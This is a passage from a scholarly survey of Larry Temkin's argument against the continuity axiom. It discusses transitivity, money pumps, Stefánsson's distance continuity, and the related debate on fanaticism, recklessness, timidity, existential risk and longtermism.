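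The Essentially Comparative View supports intransitivity less than it may seem to. Toby Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that, on its most plausible interpretations, the view is necessary but not sufficient for intransitivity. Voorhoeve accepts that value may depend on the alternatives, and keeps transitivity by including the alternatives in the description of each outcome. Curing billions of people of a very slight impairment when nobody's life is at stake is then a different outcome from curing them when it means letting someone die. Once we separate these outcomes, the ranking no longer needs to be circular. Temkin objects that we then lose the main practical benefit of transitivity, the ability to find the best option by comparing fixed options two at a time.

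Giving up transitivity doesn't immediately block the second theorem of Arrhenius and Rabinowicz either, because its proof never uses transitivity. To block it, a follower of Temkin would have to reject the premise that anything exactly as good as a slightly worse thing is also slightly worse. The Essentially Comparative View allows this. Temkin ties a more general principle, that two equally good things compare in the same way with any third thing, to the Internal Aspects View.

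Another objection to giving up transitivity is that intransitive preferences can be exploited. Suppose someone rejects only transitivity and accepts the rest of the argument. They find the sure million exactly as good as the first lottery in the chain, and each lottery exactly as good as the next, but they find the last lottery, with its risk of ruin, much worse than the sure million. If offered a penny for each exchange, they would trade all the way down the chain, then pay a large sum to get the million back. According to Voorhoeve, Temkin denies that this is enough to make someone irrational, and Voorhoeve is sympathetic to that view. Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), finds such arguments compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity. If he is right, continuity is the axiom to give up.

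### Jensen's objection

Karsten Klint Jensen, who proved the stronger version of the theorem, doesn't think there is a real puzzle. His result depends only on how the outcomes are ranked, whereas Temkin appeals to intuitions about the size of gains and losses. Jensen argues that these intuitions come from two incompatible ideas of how value adds up, and that on either idea one of Temkin's principles is implausible.

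If value is additive, gains and losses count in proportion to their size and probability. A good enough chance of gaining a dollar can then outweigh a tiny risk of ruin, so we have no reason to accept the anti-continuity judgement. If value isn't additive, and some losses are too serious for any chance of a trivial gain to make up for them, we have no reason to expect continuity at every step of a series that ends in such a loss. According to Jensen, all that remains is an unsurprising corollary of expected utility theory.

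A defender can reply that Temkin uses both ideas on purpose. He thinks it appropriate to multiply intensity by duration when comparing neighbouring pains, but not when comparing torture with mosquito bites, and on the Essentially Comparative View these two positions are compatible. This answers the charge of confusion, but someone who wants to keep transitivity can't use it, because it relies on the same view that puts transitivity in doubt. A more modest reply is that many people find each of the principles plausible before they see the proof. If they have been relying on two incompatible ideas of value without noticing, that is worth knowing, even if the proof is simple.

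### Continuity at a distance

Stefánsson rejects independence on other grounds, so he asks whether the conflict arises without it. He considers a person who, when no risk is involved, wants as much as possible of some continuous quantity, such as lifetime income. He replaces independence with downward trade-off, the principle that if the worse prize in a lottery becomes one step worse, some increase in the probability of the better prize exactly makes up for it.

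Continuity for neighbours implies that a sure $1,000,000 is exactly as good as some lottery on $1,000,001 and $999,999. Downward trade-off implies that this lottery is exactly as good as one on $1,000,001 and $999,998 with a higher chance of the better prize. Repeating this step lowers the worse prize by a dollar at a time to $0, while the probability of the better prize rises without reaching 1. For a person who values every dollar equally, it rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then to 3/4, and finally to 1,000,000/1,000,001. Transitivity then implies that the sure $1,000,000 is exactly as good as the last lottery. The proof does not need substitution, because no lottery appears inside another. Stefánsson adds a similar principle for improvements in the better prize, and with both principles he can derive continuity in full.

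For the millionaire, this argument needs continuity only once, at the top of the series, so restricting continuity to non-catastrophic outcomes doesn't block the argument. Stefánsson also restricts downward trade-off, so that the worse prize can't fall into the catastrophic range. The person can then trade all the non-catastrophic outcomes against one another and still share Temkin's judgement about catastrophes.

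Stefánsson suggests that such a person might still accept some risk of catastrophe for a big enough improvement. He calls this condition "distance continuity". Under it, a sure outcome is exactly as good as some lottery between a better outcome and a catastrophe if and only if the better outcome is far enough above the sure one. He measures this distance by the number of places between the two outcomes in the ranking, as a share of the total number of outcomes.

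In his example there are ten outcomes, from O1, the only catastrophe, up to O10, and the required distance is 0.7, or seven places. The person can accept some risk of O1 to move from O2 to O9, from O2 to O10 or from O3 to O10. Every other improvement is too small, so someone who already has O4 or better will never accept a lottery between O1 and a better outcome.

Requiring a distance of seven places is demanding. O8 is only six places above O2, so no lottery on O8 and O1 is exactly as good as O2. If this is because all of them are worse, the person prefers the second-worst outcome for certain to a 99.9999% chance of the third-best. Requiring a distance of two places is more moderate. The person then refuses every risk of O1 to move from O9 to O10, but accepts some risk of it to move from O8 to O10. This is closer to the reaction of someone who would risk ruin for a billion dollars but not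 for one dollar.

Stefánsson himself has doubts about the proposal. Counting places may measure distance poorly if some steps on the ranking are much bigger than others. Wlodek Rabinowicz also pointed out to him that people who share the anti-continuity judgement might reject distance continuity altogether, because they think no improvement, however large, is worth any risk of catastrophe to someone already well off. Stefánsson finds that position too extreme.

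## What the essay means for tiny probabilities and fanaticism

Temkin's millionaire refuses to risk disaster for a trivial gain, even though the risk is tiny. A later debate concerns the reverse case, in which someone gives up a sure good for a tiny chance of an enormous one.

Few works in that debate cite the 2001 essay. Temkin supervised one of the main early texts, Nick Beckstead's dissertation *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), but its bibliography lists six works by Temkin without including the essay. In a footnote, Beckstead says that Temkin's 2012 book discusses a related series of cases, aimed at the continuity axiom. A chapter of the dissertation grew into Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023), which refers readers to the 2012 book for the case against transitivity and remarks that the book's argument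 about probabilities "works quite differently" from theirs. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) and Russell's *On two arguments for fanaticism* (2023) also cite only the book, and only on transitivity. The exception is Stefánsson, who starts from the essay itself.

### The devil's 50,000 deals

Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for 10 years and works with probability 0.999. Next he offers 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on, so that deal n promises 10^n years with probability 0.999^n. Each deal multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks better than the one before. After 50,000 deals, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and almost certainly dies that night.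 (In his dissertation, Beckstead used 10,000 deals at 0.9999 each and put the final chance at about 1 in 20,000. It is actually about 37%, so the later numbers make the point much better.)

Recklessness is the view that for any finite payoff and any probability above zero, however small, some larger finite payoff at that probability is better than the first payoff for certain. Someone who holds this view should take all the deals. Timidity is the view that for some payoff, no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight drop in probability, however strictly we define "slight". Someone who holds this view should stop taking the deals at some point.

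Any transitive theory about the value of risky prospects must be timid or reckless. If the theory isn't timid, we can start with any sure payoff and repeatedly lower its probability slightly, each time raising the payoff enough to make the new prospect better. A finite number of steps takes the probability from 1 down to any level above zero. By transitivity, the last prospect is better than the sure payoff, so the theory is reckless.

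Like the devil's deals, Temkin's argument joins many small steps by transitivity, but in his series the worst prize keeps getting worse. In the devil's deals the worst outcome is always death that night, while the best prize grows and becomes less likely. This makes it harder to reply to the devil's deals that the chain breaks at some point. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz could say that Temkin's chain breaks somewhere around the income a person needs for a satisfactory life. Beckstead and Thomas point out that there is no natural threshold between high and low probabilities, so it is hard to see why one drop of 0.1% should matter more than another. Wilkinson, who defends recklessness, still concedes that an opponent may consider an unknown or vague threshold a minor drawback.

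### What each answer costs

Timid theories can make the comparison between our options depend, strangely, on things we cannot influence. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that n people will exist in another galaxy with probability p, whatever we do. We can create either n people here with a tiny probability q, or N people here with probability p, where N is a trillion times n and p is a trillion times q. The second option seems obviously better. But suppose that the N people would exist if and only if the distant people do, and the n people here only if the distant people don't. Counting everyone, the first option then gives n people with probability p + q, and the second gives n + N people with the slightly lower probability p. A timid theory implies that in some case like this the second option is no better.

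The objection assumes that lives we can't affect should make no difference to how our options compare. Russell shows that this can't hold in every case if populations can be of any size and only the number of happy lives matters. Suppose we flip a coin until it lands heads, then flip a bonus coin. W is 2 lives if the first heads comes on flip one, 4 if on flip two, 8 if on flip three, and so on. X is one life if the bonus coin lands heads, and one less than twice W if it lands tails. Y is the same with heads and tails reversed. X and Y each offer 1 life with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/8, and so on, always one life fewer than W at the same probability. So W is better than either. If distant lives make no difference, then W here and W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But both combinations always contain exactly 2W lives, so neither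 can be better.

Restricted versions of the assumption avoid this contradiction and still support recklessness. Russell finds all the consistent positions strange and thinks it is too early to be confident in any of them.

The problems with recklessness are clearest when infinite goods are possible. In an example of Wilkinson's, $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or pay for research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Under recklessness, the research is the better choice however small the chance, because a large enough finite number of lives would already justify it. Wilkinson accepts this conclusion, but Beckstead and Thomas find it deeply troubling and call such theories "infinity-obsessed".

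An infinity-obsessed theory also violates continuity. Let A be infinitely many blissful lives, B one life saved and Z nothing. Every lottery (A, p, Z) with p above zero is better than B, so none is equally good. Temkin's millionaire violates continuity in the opposite direction, because every lottery is *worse* than the sure million. So someone who accepts recklessness to keep expected utility theory still loses one of its axioms, unless they can rule out infinite goods. Beckstead singles out continuity as an assumption that fails in infinite cases.

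### Continuity is not recklessness

For finite goods, the two conditions are quite different. Continuity requires that there be a suitable probability for any three given outcomes, whereas under recklessness the probability is given and there must be a large enough payoff.

| Condition | What we start with | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Any three outcomes, A better than B and B better than Z | Some probability p makes (A, p, Z) exactly as good as B |
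| Anti-continuity judgement | Some outcomes where A is barely better than B and Z is vastly worse | No probability makes the lottery as good as B |
| Recklessness | Any sure payoff and any probability above zero | Some larger payoff at that probability is better |
| Timidity | Some payoff and two probabilities, as close together as we like | No larger payoff makes up for the lower probability |

A person can satisfy continuity without being reckless. Suppose that x years of happy life have a utility of x/(1 + x). One year then has a utility of 0.5, nine years 0.9 and ninety-nine years 0.99, and no number of years reaches 1. Continuity holds, as it does for any real-valued utility function. For example, nine years for certain is exactly as good as a 10/11 chance of ninety-nine years and otherwise nothing. But a person with this utility function is not reckless, because they prefer one sure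 year to a 50% chance of any number of years, which has an expected utility below 0.5.

This person takes the devil's first three deals and stops. The third, 1,000 years with probability 0.999^3, has an expected utility of about 0.996007. At the next probability, 0.999^4, no payoff has an expected utility above 0.996006. The person would therefore refuse any number of years at that probability, which is what timidity means.

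Yet the same person disagrees with Temkin about the extra dollar. If a yearly income of x dollars has a utility of x/(1 + x), they will trade a sure $1,000,000 for a gamble between $1,000,001 and $0 whenever the chance of getting $0 is below about 1 in a trillion.

Temkin's refusal isn't timid either. A timid person refuses to accept a particular drop in probability, however large the gain, whereas Temkin refuses a trivial gain whatever the probability. His refusal would become timid only if it extended to every possible improvement, even a billion dollars a year, which is the stronger view Rabinowicz raised against distance continuity.

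Rejecting continuity does not protect anyone from recklessness either. A person could refuse to risk ruin for a dollar, however small the risk, and still accept all 50,000 of the devil's deals, where the worst outcome is a death that would have happened anyway.

Russell also defines a negative form of fanaticism, which is closer to Temkin's judgement. It holds that for any sure loss and any probability above zero, there is some finite loss so bad that the sure loss is better than that probability of suffering it. For someone who could have $1,000,001, keeping the million means accepting a sure loss of one dollar. Negative fanaticism lets the disaster get worse as the probability falls, whereas Temkin judges that avoiding a fixed disaster, an income of $0, is worth the dollar at *every* probability. His claim is narrower because it covers only a trivial sure loss, but it is stronger for that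 loss. People who find fanaticism absurd therefore can't simply cite the millionaire example in support of their view.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. Nicholas Smith (2014) and Bradley Monton (2019) have defended versions of this idea, which is attractive partly because it seems to prevent recklessness. The devil's last ticket has a negligible chance of working, so we would treat it as worthless.

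But ignoring tiny probabilities reverses Temkin's verdict on his gamble. If we ignore a 1 in 10^21 risk of ruin, the lottery between $1,000,001 and $0 becomes a sure $1,000,001, which is better than a sure $1,000,000.

Continuity can still fail, though for a different reason. Suppose that a person values every dollar equally and ignores all probabilities below 1 in 1,000. The gamble is worth about $999,001 to this person at a risk of 1 in 1,000, and $1,000,001 at any lower risk. Its value jumps past $1,000,000, so no probability makes it exactly as good as the sure million. A person who ignores small probabilities can therefore violate continuity and still take the gamble that Temkin refuses. If the threshold were 1 in a billion, the gamble would still be exactly as good as the sure million at a risk of 1 in 1,000,001.

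Beckstead and Thomas note another problem with the simple rule. If we describe outcomes in enough detail, every one may fall below the threshold, and we can't ignore them all. Their improved version, tail discounting, ignores the unusually good and unusually bad ends of a lottery except to break ties. This doesn't help Temkin, because ruin falls in the ignored bad end, and the gamble is already ahead by a dollar, so there is no tie to break.

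According to Wilkinson, the version Smith prefers sets the threshold below the probability of the least likely outcome when a lottery has finitely many outcomes. Ruin then counts in Temkin's gamble, but the payoff in the devil's last deal also counts, so recklessness remains possible.

Smith argues for a threshold because real people can't calculate with unlimited precision. If we may ignore outcomes with probability 0, we must also be allowed to ignore outcomes with probabilities below some small number ε. Wilkinson replies that the same tolerance should apply to the new rule, so we could then ignore outcomes below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all outcomes. This repeats the paradox of the heap with probabilities instead of dollars.

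Wilkinson also argues that our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, many people thought that an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than an operation with no risk. In another, people would not pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings weaken the intuition against recklessness, but they weaken Temkin's intuition less. People who ignore small risks would take the gamble for the extra dollar, so ignoring small risks can't explain why people refuse it.

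### An extra minute against the future of humanity

Stefánsson applies the anti-continuity judgement to society as a whole. Suppose a planner can either secure a fantastic future for certain or gamble on the same future with one person living one more minute of happy life. The gamble carries some risk of an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A rational planner who accepts continuity would take the gamble if the risk were small enough.

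Bostrom's "maxipok" rule is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Any gamble between A and C lowers that probability, so the rule requires choosing B over every such gamble. As Stefánsson points out, this violates continuity.

Taken literally, maxipok goes much further than the judgement about the extra minute. It would also forbid accepting the tiniest additional risk of catastrophe in exchange for a thousand extra years of happiness for everyone alive. This gives avoiding catastrophe lexical priority over everything else, with all the problems that lexical priority brings. But Bostrom offers maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer.

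Expected value theory can support almost the same policy as maxipok without violating continuity. Russell cites a 2003 estimate of Bostrom's on which reducing existential risk by 1 in 10^24 is better than saving 100,000 lives. This makes humanity's future worth more than 10^29 lives. If a life lasts 80 years, one minute is about a 42-millionth of a life. A planner who maximised expected value would then risk the future for an extra minute of life only if the risk were below about 1 in 4 × 10^36. That planner would agree with a follower of maxipok in any choice about a minute that a government could face, but they would disagree about larger benefits.

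### Temkin on the far future

In *Being Good in a World of Need* (2022), Temkin criticises the use of such calculations in longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a programme called Poverty Elimination would give 100 million people 75 years of life at a quality of 100, instead of 15 years at a quality of −50. The total gain is 825 billion units of utility.

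The alternative is Asteroid Deflector. There is a 1 in 250,000 chance that an asteroid will wipe out life on Earth in the next 200 years, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the device will work, so funding it raises humanity's chance of survival by 4 in a billion. If humanity survives, there is a 90% chance of a future in which 100 billion people are alive at any time, with a quality of life of 200, for 500 million years. The expected value of that future is 9 × 10^21 units. Funding the device therefore has an expected value of 36 trillion units, more than 43 times the value of Poverty Elimination.

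Suppose that more money becomes available, and that Asteroid Deflector has a 1 in 20 chance of failing because of a faulty component. A backup machine is worth 1.8 trillion units, so expected utility theory also ranks it above helping the poor. If the backup has a 50% chance of failing, a second backup is worth 900 billion, which is still more than the 825 billion from helping the poor. Someone following expected utility theory would now have passed over the same 100 million people three times, the last time for a 1 in 10 billion chance of saving humanity.

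Temkin would help the poor at the first opportunity. He doesn't dispute the arithmetic, and he supports spending significant resources on existential risks, but he regards expected utility theory as "a tool, nothing more".

This verdict doesn't follow from the 2001 essay. Helping the poor means accepting a slightly higher risk of extinction, whereas someone who refused every such risk, as maxipok requires, would build the deflector and both backups. Temkin can hold both views because transforming 100 million lives is not a trivial gain. But together the views imply that whether a tiny risk of catastrophe is acceptable depends on how much we stand to gain by taking it, which is also true under distance continuity.

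Beckstead replied to Temkin in correspondence that deflecting asteroids may be one of the least effective ways to reduce existential risk. He said that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their resources, expect work on nuclear weapons policy, artificial intelligence and threats to liberal democracy to be thousands or millions of times more effective. William MacAskill, another leading effective altruist, thinks that reducing global catastrophic risks can be more cost-effective than a top malaria charity even if we count only deaths in the next 100 years. If they are right, the practical case for this work doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or on a vast future. Temkin answers that once we have funded all the better projects, the theory would still favor funding Asteroid Deflector over helping the poor.

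That answer is correct if value grows in proportion to the number of happy lives, but expected utility theory doesn't require that it does. With a bounded utility function, a future of 500 million years may be worth too little to outweigh Poverty Elimination at odds of 4 in a billion, and every axiom, including continuity, still holds. The example is therefore better evidence against unbounded value than against expected utility theory. But bounding utility means accepting timidity, which strangely makes the right choice depend on distant galaxies.

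In *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism*, Yeoh (2025) objects to the idea that we can rank all possible futures on a single scale of welfare. He draws on Temkin's work on intransitivity and on Ruth Chang's view that two values can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, though neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. Intransitivity provides a way out of the trilemma, but parity alone doesn't, because timidity requires only that the likelier payoff be *no worse* than any larger, slightly less likely one. Someone who finds the two on a par, however large the second payoff gets, is therefore already timid. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to accept intransitivity, but they think that becoming more confident in it is a fair reaction to their paradox.
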